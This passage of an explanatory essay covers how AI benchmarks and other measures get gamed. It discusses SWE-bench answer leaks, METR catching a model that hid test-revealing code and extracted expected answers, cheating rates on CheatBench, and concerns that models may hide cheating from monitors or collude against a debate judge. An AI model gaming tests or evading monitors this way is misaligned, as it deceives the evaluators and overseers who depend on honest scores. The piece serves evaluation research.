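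Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the strongest debaters were 400 rating points above the first judge, and that the success rate would fall as the gap grew. The estimate accounts for a chain in which each trusted model helps to oversee a somewhat stronger one. It doesn't cover debates in which one debater is stronger than the other. It also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, though Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

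When both debaters are copies of one model, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, their general ability is equal. But the copies are likely to miss the same flaws, as KataGo's copies did with the ring attack, and the judge would then have to notice those flaws without help from either side.

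## What happens to measures in use

Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell when their solver began to fool the judge. People who rely on a measure in practice seldom have correct answers to check it against. Money and attention depend on exam results, search rankings and AI leaderboards, so people have strong reasons to game them, and observers can watch how they do it. But there is rarely a control group, and nobody can rerun the same years with a different measure to find out how much of a rise in scores is real.

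### A coding test whose answers leaked

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used for about 18 months to compare their models. Each problem comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was at the time, and writes a fix. It succeeds only if the repaired code passes tests that the model isn't shown.

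OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting it. Software engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In most of these, the tests required details that the problem description left out. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it gave the function any other name.

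Such flaws lower scores. They affected about 82 of the 500 problems, so a programmer who solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, and the best model was already close to that.

Leaked answers raise scores. The projects are public, and developers train their models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, yet the model's written reasoning included the parameter and the approximate version of the software that introduced it, 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. A fairly small leak can therefore distort comparisons between the best models, though this doesn't prove that leaks caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

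OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem and could adapt its approach to the answers. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. As an adaptive opponent, GPT-5 exposed a fault in the measure rather than a weakness in the models' coding. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected problems, so nobody can subtract the effect of leaks from a model's score. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

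OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In two reviews described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, investigator agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a group of engineers judged 34.1% broken.

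If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, but the engineers chose this as the main fault for only 9.4% of all tasks, so at least 5 points must come from tasks with other main faults, such as tests that demand unstated details. A model may pass those by correctly guessing a project's conventions, or because it has seen the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

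### One model with three scores

Models can also exploit the scoring itself. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

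The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure, its usual practice, underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success mixes programming skill with skill at breaking tests. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Such tasks were already scarce, since only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January collection take people eight hours or more (METR 2026).

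METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The problem is worse when models cheat at different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that cheating rates on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. If models differ this much on other tests too, how evaluators treat cheating could change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

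A low rate of cheating is hard to interpret. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warns that training may teach models to hide cheating from the programs that monitor them. METR similarly says it could become more concerned about future models if their bad behaviour largely disappeared.

### Separating progress from leaks and exploits

A rising score may come from real progress, leaked answers or exploited scoring. To help separate these causes, an evaluator can write new problems of the same kind and keep the scoring, or keep the old problems and repair the scoring.

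| Cause of a high score | New problems, same scoring | Old problems, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Real progress | Stays high | Stays high |
| Leaked answers | Falls | Stays high |
| Exploited scoring | Stays high | Falls |

In practice the causes overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, leaked knowledge was especially useful where the tests required details that nobody could work out from the task description.

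In the best-known use of new problems, Recht and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on new photographs. Researchers had for years compared classifiers on the same part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they think happened because the new photographs were slightly harder, but the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Gains on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one. If developers had mainly been fitting their classifiers to the old photographs, the later gains should have shrunk on the new test.

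Years of reuse did far less damage to ImageNet than the worst-case bound on test-set reuse allows, probably because its users wanted better classifiers and weren't attacking the test. The classifiers also had no access to the scoring program. The ImageNet result is good evidence that a fixed test can keep ranking systems correctly for years, but it doesn't cover systems with opportunities those classifiers lacked, such as a language model that has read the solutions or an agent that can search the computer it is being tested on.

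### Tests that change

One remedy for leaked answers is to keep changing the questions. Dynabench, which Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, asked people to write examples that a current model got wrong. This resembles Sudhir's steady supply of adversarial examples, but it makes models harder to compare, because a test built from one model's mistakes is unusually hard for that model. LiveBench takes a simpler approach and updates its questions every month from recent sources, which are less likely to be in the training data.

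Kaggle's Game Arena, which opened in 2025, has models play each other at games such as chess. The rules determine who wins, and a model can't memorise a whole game in advance because the positions depend on its opponent's moves. As in Liu and colleagues' training games, the designers can measure winning exactly, but it is only a proxy for general ability.

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study when changing the questions is enough. In their model, an evaluator wants AI systems to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. A developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will test, and the developer then builds the system it expects to score best.

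If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best outcome when the evaluator doesn't know every task, because the list may omit an important one. If the evaluator instead keeps the list secret and tests one task drawn from it at random, the developer prepares for whatever it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

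In the three-question exam, suppose the examiner knows only about A and B. A student who knows this ignores C, which leaves the true goal at 0.47, as before. A student who thinks all three kinds of question are equally likely prepares for all of them and reaches 0.58, even though the examiner can't ask about C.

The advantage comes from the student's ignorance, so it fades as they see more questions. Suppose the student starts with beliefs equivalent to having seen one question of each kind. After three questions on A and three on B, they put the chance of C at one in nine and give it 3% of their time. The true goal's value is then 0.52, and it falls towards 0.47 with further exams.

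Truong and colleagues bound the loss from the developer's mistaken beliefs in a single round by

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi).$$

Here $\mu$ gives each task's importance to society, $\tilde\pi$ gives the developer's belief about what the test will cover, and $B$ is the largest difference that a choice of system can make on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\tilde\pi$ assign to the same group of tasks. The bound is loose. For a student who is certain that C won't come up, it allows a loss of 1.33, but the actual loss is 0.11. It still shows that the loss is zero when the developer's beliefs about the test match the tasks' importance to society.

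Over many rounds, the evaluator has to choose between precise scores and secrecy. If each test has $k$ tasks and there are $N$ tasks in all, the bound on the loss after $t$ rounds grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+N}.$$

With 400 tasks, this fraction reaches one half after 100 rounds if each round uses four tasks, and after 13 rounds if each uses 32. But using 32 tasks per round cuts the random error in a score to about a third of what it is with four.

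New questions of the same kinds only slow this down, because the developer gradually learns which kinds the evaluator uses. To stop it, the evaluator has to find out what the test omits and add it. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these omissions through user complaints and regular checks of what the test covers. They simulated 200 rounds with data from 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, treating its questions as mixtures of eight skills. The evaluator could initially test four of them. The loss kept growing without such corrections, but with them it rose at first and then fell, and faster correction kept it lower.

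The simulated evaluator finds the largest gaps most often, which favors the method, because real evaluators may hear mostly about faults that users notice easily. The model also assumes that every task has an accurate score, so it leaves out the kind of cheating that METR found. Even so, it supports Sudhir on an important point, because a measure that changes can outperform every published fixed list, provided the changes add what was missing.

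METR made a change of this kind in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models, which include longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with automatic scoring continued to look exponential, so the older collection alone would have made the models look much more capable.

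Naam makes a broader version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI systems handle much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends suggest. He blames this partly on evaluators' preference for tasks with a clear pass or fail. Employees choose what to hand over, so everyday work isn't a controlled test either, but it includes the untidy tasks that benchmarks tend to leave out.

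### Rivals change, voters stay the same

LMArena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The rivals keep changing, so an answer that wins this year may lose next year. This makes the ranking a game-set objective, but the voters are the judges, and their biases can stay the same. If they like long answers, every developer has a reason to make answers longer. When all developers do so equally, the ranking stays the same and users have longer answers to read. As with El and Zou's sellers, no model can point out flaws in its rival's answer.

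Developers have also exploited how the site works. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the best rating would still be about 20 points too high on average, by luck. Further votes on the published version would remove this error, but not the advantage a company gains by testing 27 styles and learning which one voters prefer. Voters will still prefer that style next month, whether or not it makes the answers more accurate.

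### Search results and school tests

Search engine rankings are one of the longest-running examples of a measure that changes in response to gaming. Operators revise the ranking rules, and the owners of low-quality sites look for ways around the new rules. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024) tracked the results of several search engines for thousands of product-review queries over a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to show more signs of search engine optimisation, more affiliate links, and lower text quality. Spam often decreased when operators changed the rules, but the improvement was mostly temporary.

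Spammers adapt constantly, but they make money when a poor page ranks highly, so they try to hide its faults. The operator has to find those faults without their help. The study can't show what the results would have been if the operators had stopped revising the rules. They might have been far worse, in which case the revisions helped a great deal even though quality never settled at a high level.

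Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Adding tests in those subjects helps, but it takes up teaching time and doesn't reduce cheating if pupils can cheat on every test in the same way. He also describes a British check on young children's reading that was designed to identify children who needed help but soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

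Education authorities often keep tests similar from year to year so that they can compare scores, but this makes it easier for teachers to coach pupils for the test. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2012) proposes a way to pay teachers without comparing scores between years. Each pupil competes with pupils elsewhere who had similar results before the year began. A pupil who does better than 70 out of 100 of them has a percentile of 70, and the teacher's bonus depends on the average percentile of the class.

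Because only the order of the pupils matters, the authority can use completely different questions and formats each year, which makes old papers much less useful for coaching. In Barlevy and Neal's model, the right prize leads teachers to put in the socially best effort. This result is theoretical and assumes that the test reflects what pupils should learn. If no version of the test covers art, the prize still gives teachers no reason to teach it.

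Ranking also hides general progress. If every pupil in the country learns twice as much, the average percentile stays the same. An authority that wants to measure the improvement needs a separate test with stable questions, and it should not tie teachers' pay to the results, so that teachers have less reason to coach for the test.

### What unpredictable measures cost

Manheim's secret, randomised and after-the-fact measures all make it harder to prepare for a particular test, and each has its own costs.

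A secret measure works best when its designer uses it once and then replaces it. People can work out what earns rewards by seeing who gets them, as Truong and colleagues describe. Managers may also reveal the measure if their own reputations depend on the results. And if participants don't understand the measure's goal, the rewards will seem arbitrary and motivate nobody.

Choosing the measure after the fact lets the designer ignore gamed results, but it can also let them justify a decision already made for other reasons. Manheim recommends leaving only part of the measure undecided, such as the weights of its components, and having someone with no direct stake decide it. Participants still have to wait longer to learn how they did, which weakens the incentive.

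With a randomised measure, chance might decide whether a school's reading or science results count for more this year. The school then has less to gain from concentrating on one subject, but two equally good schools can get different rewards. Random weights may also fail to reflect how much each subject matters. Manheim suggests combining this method with a delayed choice by announcing the lottery in advance and holding it after the year ends, so that everyone knows the weights could not have been picked to favour a particular school.

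All three methods make results from different years harder to compare. A designer can link the scores by repeating a few old questions in each new test, but participants have the most reason to memorize those questions.
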